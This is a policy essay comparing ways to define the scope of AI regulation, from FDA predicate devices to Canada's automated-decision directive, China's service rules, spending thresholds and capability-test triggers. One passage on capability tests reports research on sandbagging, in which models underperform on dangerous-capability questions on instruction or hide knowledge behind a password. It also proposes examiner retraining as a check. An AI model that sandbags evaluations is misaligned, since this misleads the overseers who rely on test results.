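Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, traced the predicates (the earlier devices used as the basis for clearance) of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of the AI devices had a direct predicate without AI. For example, a program that measures a lung nodule after a radiologist has outlined it might be the predicate for an AI program that draws the outline itself.

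The FDA still reviewed those devices, and it can ask for test results on the new technology. Because it compares devices by function, a maker gains nothing by avoiding the word "AI". But the reviewer mainly asks whether the device is as good as its predicate, which may have been cleared on the same basis. If each device may be slightly less accurate than the one before, the loss can accumulate over several generations, as it did for the résumé ranker. The older program's record is also of little use in predicting how a neural network will fail. When a measuring tool fails, it gives a wrong number for a nodule that the radiologist has seen, while a network that draws the outline can leave out part of the nodule.

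## Definitions designed to be harder to escape

The FDA decides whether software is a medical device regardless of whether it is AI. Schuett (2019) argued in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* that the scope of AI laws should not depend on whether a system is AI either. Lawmakers and researchers have since tried or proposed several other ways to set the scope of these laws, and most of them close some loopholes while opening others.

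### Laws without the term "AI"

Schuett drew up six requirements for a legal definition, partly from constitutional principles. EU law must not go further than its purpose requires, for example, and American courts can strike down a statute if people have to guess at its meaning. He then checked whether existing definitions of AI met the requirements.

| Requirement | Do definitions of AI meet it? |
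|---|---|
| Leaves out cases that need no regulation | No, they cover programs that play games |
| Covers the cases that do need it | No, some leave out systems that fail at their task |
| Gives a clear answer in each case | No, most depend on the meaning of "intelligence" |
| Makes sense to people without expert knowledge | Debatable |
| Takes little effort to apply | Debatable |
| Survives technical progress | Yes, some are decades old |

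Some definitions cover only systems that achieve their goals, so they would exclude a self-driving car that often failed to notice pedestrians. The European Commission came close to the same mistake in 2025, when it excluded machine learning that performs no better than a basic statistical rule.

One objection is that courts deal with vague terms all the time. Schuett replied that "AI" is vaguer than most, and that leaving the definition to judges would only give them the same problem.

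He proposed that lawmakers start from the risk they want to reduce and then name its causes, which could be a technique, an application or a capability. Since none of these is enough alone, he suggested combining them. One of his examples is a law on "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning", a technique in which software learns from labelled data.

The technique part of this proposal fits newer technology poorly. In a version of the paper from 2021 or later, Schuett linked reinforcement learning to games, robots and recommendation systems. Developers now use it to train most leading language models, so a law on reinforcement learning would cover nearly every major chatbot. But it would miss DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model, which learned from the answers of a model trained that way. In the law on facial recognition, the words "based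 on supervised learning" mainly give suppliers grounds to argue that the law doesn't cover their software. A person whom the software wrongly identified would be no better off if the supplier had trained it mostly on unlabelled images.

Schuett also thought that a recruiting system based on "a simple statistical approach" posed less risk than one based on supervised learning. But under the definition he used, a logistic regression fitted to past hiring decisions is supervised learning.

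Definitions based on capabilities have held up better, although capabilities are also hard to define. For laws on much more advanced AI, Schuett suggested a trigger based on an agent's ability "to iteratively improve its own performance". That describes an AI system that designs its own successor, but it could also describe a spam filter that learns from corrections.

He called the term "AI" in the Commission's 2021 draft an "empty shell" because the lists of techniques and uses determined which systems the draft covered. The list of techniques has since been removed, so the term itself now helps determine what is covered, as the dispute over logistic regression shows.

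In *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission*, Glauner (2022) recommended that the EU define banned and high-risk uses without any reference to AI, because developers might achieve the same thing by other methods. Glauner wanted less regulation, and he objected that the draft treated any program that computes a mean as AI. Even so, a law that followed his recommendation could have covered Robodebt, the Australian benefits scheme that relied on averaging.

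### Any method that assists a decision

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a rule for federal departments, covers "any technology that either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", including hand-written rules and regression as well as neural networks. It applies when a department uses such a system for an administrative decision, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.

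The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive still applies when an officer makes the final decision, as long as the officer sees a score, recommendation or summary from the system before deciding. A department's résumé ranker would be covered even if it used a hand-written formula. It would also be covered if it only summarised applications, although that would put it outside Colorado's law.

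Canada also moved in the opposite direction from California and Colorado. During a review of the directive, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed replacing "recommend" with "support" because departments were unsure how much a system had to contribute to a decision before the directive applied.

The directive does not cover systems that only calculate or that apply a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18. It does cover rules that people developed with their own judgment, and officials decided that Robodebt would assume people earned the same amount every fortnight. The directive would therefore probably have covered Robodebt if the department's lawyers had noticed that distinction, though officials might have described the averaging as a calculation.

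The directive doesn't cover national security systems or the Canada Revenue Agency, the latter because of the statute that governs the agency. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt until a department significantly modifies them. The government interprets this exemption more strictly than the EU seems likely to interpret its own rule on old systems. Using an old system for a new group of people or giving it to another department ends the exemption.

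The wide scope has not guaranteed compliance. Departments must publish an algorithmic impact assessment before they use a system, but they had published only 18 when The Conversation ran *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*. In November 2025 the government released a register of 409 AI systems in 42 institutions. Many are chatbots or search tools that play no part in decisions about individuals, so most of the 409 may not need an assessment. One that might is a border agency tool that helps flag high-risk travellers and draws on 28 banks of personal data. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed the register and found that entries rarely explain how much discretion officers keep, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell which systems the directive covers.

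The main objection is that a rule this broad would be too expensive for private companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite a failed Texas bill, HB 1709. The bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

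### A broad definition with few duties

Canada limits the burden on departments by varying their duties with a system's impact. The 2023 version of the directive has four impact levels. At Level I, where the effects are slight and easily reversed, the department doesn't have to get an expert review, notify the public or train staff, but it must publish its impact assessment and a general explanation of common decisions. At Level IV, where the effects are permanent, experts must review the system, a person must make the final decision, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve the system.

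In the invented market from the first section, the broad definition covered 41 harmless systems. If a short form costs a tenth as much as a full review, the burden on those systems falls from 41 units to 4.1. But someone then has to use the forms to decide which systems need the full review. The broad definition covered 19 dangerous systems and the narrow one covered 12, so the broad definition does better only if the person reading the forms picks out at least 13 of the 19.

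The organisation that runs the system usually fills in the form, so at this stage it still classifies its own system. But the authority is better off than under the AI Act's definition, because it has a list of systems and a written answer it can check. A company that decides its program is not an AI system under the Act leaves no such record.

Small firms might still find the forms a nuisance. A company that spends two hours on each of 30 minor tools would need 60 hours, but that staff time would cost far less than even one conformity assessment. A bigger danger is that nobody reads the forms. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that a senior official approve a summary of how each system complies before the department uses the system, which would at least make one named person responsible.

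### Rules for named services

China's regulators write separate rules for particular kinds of service. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists rules on recommendation algorithms (from March 2022), synthetic media (January 2023), generative AI (August 2023) and AI companions (July 2026).

The earliest of these, translated by DigiChina as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), covers algorithms that generate content, personalise it, rank it, filter searches or dispatch work, and "other such algorithmic technologies". These categories describe what an algorithm does, so they include a news feed ranked by a hand-written formula as well as one ranked by a neural network. The open-ended wording lets regulators include new types of algorithm, but companies can't be sure what it covers.

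All providers must let users switch off personalised recommendations, but only services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must register their algorithms with the regulator and undergo a security assessment. Because the strictest scrutiny depends on political influence, an app that gave a few thousand people dangerous diet advice might avoid it.

The companion rules cover services that simulate a human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools that do not provide such interaction. Calling a companion a "study partner" should not be enough to escape the rules, because coverage depends on what the service does. A general assistant that lonely users come to treat as a friend is a harder case, since its maker may not have intended an emotional relationship.

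China also requires app stores to verify that a companion app has completed the necessary safety assessment before listing it. The developer must carry out that assessment before launch, and again when the app reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores earn money from apps, but they have less reason than the developer to overlook a missing assessment.

Rules written for a specific type of service tend to come late. Microsoft launched XiaoIce, a companion chatbot, in China in 2014, 12 years before the companion rules. Overlapping rules can reduce this problem. China's generative AI rules already applied to companion apps that used the technology, and regulators could add specific duties without waiting for a new statute.

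Regulators can also use that freedom to control speech. The 2022 rules, for example, require platforms to uphold "mainstream value orientations". A democracy that copied the method would need to limit the kinds of services and duties regulators could add.

### Regulating the developer as a company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that laws on the most advanced AI define which companies they cover, instead of which models. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Such a company's duties could extend to all its models, and to how it protects its research from theft and vets its employees.

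OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model released in 2024, outperformed many larger models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. A law based on how much a developer spends would cover it because OpenAI made it. The company could also report new capabilities at regular intervals, so nobody would need to decide whether an updated model was legally a new one.

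*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) suggests improving compute thresholds instead, by counting abandoned branches of a training run and the teacher models used for distillation. Developers could otherwise leave large parts of their work out of the total. A company's research budget already includes most of these costs if the company paid for the work itself.

A spending test would also cover a start-up that spends $2 billion a year but has no sales. California's revenue test does not treat such a company as a large developer. However, companies could try to avoid a spending test by dividing their budgets, so that one with $1.2 billion might give $400 million to each of three subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that such a scheme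 would be obvious.

Bookkeeping could be a subtler problem. The sample text counts research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing broadly capable models, so a company might record some of that work as product development to keep it from being counted. An auditor could challenge this but would have to judge the purpose of each project.

The most serious objection is that dangerous models may come from small developers. At $2 per chip-hour, DeepSeek-V3's training run would have cost under $6 million, and modifying an open model can cost much less. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and admit they have no "very good answer" for models behind the frontier. They argue that the largest companies would still need special rules because the most advanced models pose risks of their own. That is a good case for regulating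 those companies, but such rules would not cover a specialised biology model from a small firm.

Under a variant described in Lawfare, all frontier developers would have to follow the rules of a self-regulatory organisation, with appeals going to a supervising agency and then to the federal courts. This approach would still need a definition of "frontier developer".

### Triggers based on tested capabilities

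A law can also apply to a model because of what it does in tests. The AI Act's systemic-risk category formally works this way, because Article 51 refers to "high-impact capabilities", but in practice the Commission mostly presumes those capabilities from compute. A more specific law might cover any model that completes at least 20 of 50 set hacking tasks. It would apply to a small distilled model, or to a design nobody has invented yet, that reached this score, and a disclaimer in the terms of service would not exempt it.

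The result would depend heavily on how the developer ran the test. Suppose a model has a 40 percent chance of completing each task. It will complete 20 on average, but about 45 percent of the time it will complete 19 or fewer and fall outside the law. If the developer runs the test three times and reports only the lowest score, the chance of falling outside the law rises to about 83 percent, assuming the runs are independent. The developer could also lower the score by giving the model poor tools or too little time.

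Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such triggers would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, even though the public currently depends on developers to find them. They add that these capabilities are likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to measure.

A model can also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could follow instructions to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while still doing well on general ones. They also trained models to hide such knowledge unless the user gave a password. A developer could use the same methods to keep a model's test scores below a legal threshold.

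These problems are smaller if the duty to test does not depend on the result. A law could use compute or spending to determine which developers must test, let an outside examiner choose the tasks, and use the results only to decide what else the developer must do. A developer that refused to test would then break the law. Sandbagging would remain a problem, though an examiner with access to the model's weights could retrain it on similar tasks to see whether its score jumped. Small developers would still escape testing unless the regulator could also select their models for testing, for example after a tip from a researcher.

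Developers also need to know the criteria in advance. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". Developers can't game unspecified criteria or prepare to meet them, and outsiders can't tell whether the government treats competitors equally.

### Lists that regulators can amend

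Legislators can also let a regulator update a list as it becomes outdated. Under Article 7 of the AI Act, the European Commission can add high-risk uses to Annex III through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. According to the Commission's draft guidelines, Article 112 requires it to review the list every year. The Commission can also remove uses and change the conditions of the Article 6(3) exemption. If many providers stretched the meaning of "preparatory task", for example, it could tighten that condition without a new law.

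However, a new use must belong to one of the eight areas in Annex III and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. None of the areas clearly covers text-based AI companions, so the Commission probably could not follow China's example without new legislation. It also cannot change the definition of an AI system. The 2021 draft would have let it update the list of techniques, but legislators removed that power along with the list. The Commission therefore could not use Article 7 to cover a scheme like Robodebt.

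Updating a list takes time even when the regulator has the power to do it. If a harmful use became common in early 2028, the Commission might identify it in that year's review, adopt a delegated act in 2029 and give companies until 2030 to comply. That would still be faster than amending the Act, which took three years to negotiate.

Businesses may also worry that regulators will extend a law further than legislators intended. American courts have become more sceptical of such extensions. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses two reasons: courts no longer defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute, and under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. Congress could address both concerns by stating exactly what an agency may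 change. But precise limits also have drawbacks, as the problem with AI companions in the EU shows.

### Anti-avoidance clauses

Tax authorities have long dealt with companies that rearrange their business to fit an exemption, and many countries have a general rule against it. Under a 2016 EU directive, authorities must ignore an arrangement when calculating a company's tax if one of the arrangement's main purposes is to gain a tax advantage that defeats the purpose of the law, and it lacks "valid commercial reasons which reflect economic reality".

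An AI law could have a similar clause. It might say that a product remains covered if a main purpose of changing its design, description or ownership was to avoid the law, and if the change did not materially reduce the risk. For some of the cases discussed earlier, the results would be roughly these:

| Change | Still covered? |
|---|---|
| A provider renames its résumé ranker a "résumé organiser" | Yes |
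| It removes the score and the ranking | No, because the risk is lower |
| A developer splits its research among three subsidiaries to stay under a spending threshold | Yes |
| A developer cuts a training run from 1.2 × 10²⁵ to 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Only if evidence shows that it wanted to avoid the threshold |
| A developer needs less compute because its methods have improved | No, because it was not avoiding the law |

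A company's motive is hard to prove because most of the evidence is in its own files. The Commission's draft guidelines avoid this problem in their rules on disclaimers and on systems split into modules, because an authority does not have to prove why the company used a disclaimer or split the system.

The main objection to a general clause is that a company could follow the text exactly and still not know whether the law covered its product. It might then pay for assessments it did not need, or avoid a safer design because the change would look suspicious. Small firms would have the most trouble because they can least afford legal advice.

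Tax law offers some ways to limit this uncertainty. Britain's general anti-abuse rule applies only to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action, and the tax authority must consult an independent panel before using it. An AI regulator could also issue binding rulings in advance and require a company to comply from then on instead of fining it for past conduct.

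### The alternatives and five ways to escape

In the table below, "yes" means an approach largely prevents the escape, and a dash means the escape hardly arises. The ratings assume someone enforces the rules.

| Approach | Relabelled purpose | Nominal human review | Self-classification | Threshold drift | Change of technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett's mix of techniques, uses and capabilities | Partly | Partly | No | — | No, if the law names a technique |
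| Decisions by any method (Canada) | Yes | Yes | Partly, because departments publish their assessments | — | Yes |
| Named services (China) | Partly | — | Partly, because app stores check | — | Yes, for most services |
| Broad definition with few duties | Partly | Partly | Partly, because authorities have a list | Partly | Yes |
| Regulating the company | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers | Partly, because auditors can check spending | Only for large developers | Yes, for large developers |
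| Capability tests | Yes | Yes | Only with outside testers | Yes, if the required score is fixed | Yes |
| Lists that regulators can amend | Partly, after a delay | No | Partly, after a delay | Yes, after a delay | No, under the AI Act |
| Anti-avoidance clause | Yes, if deliberate | Yes, if deliberate | Partly | No | Only if deliberate |
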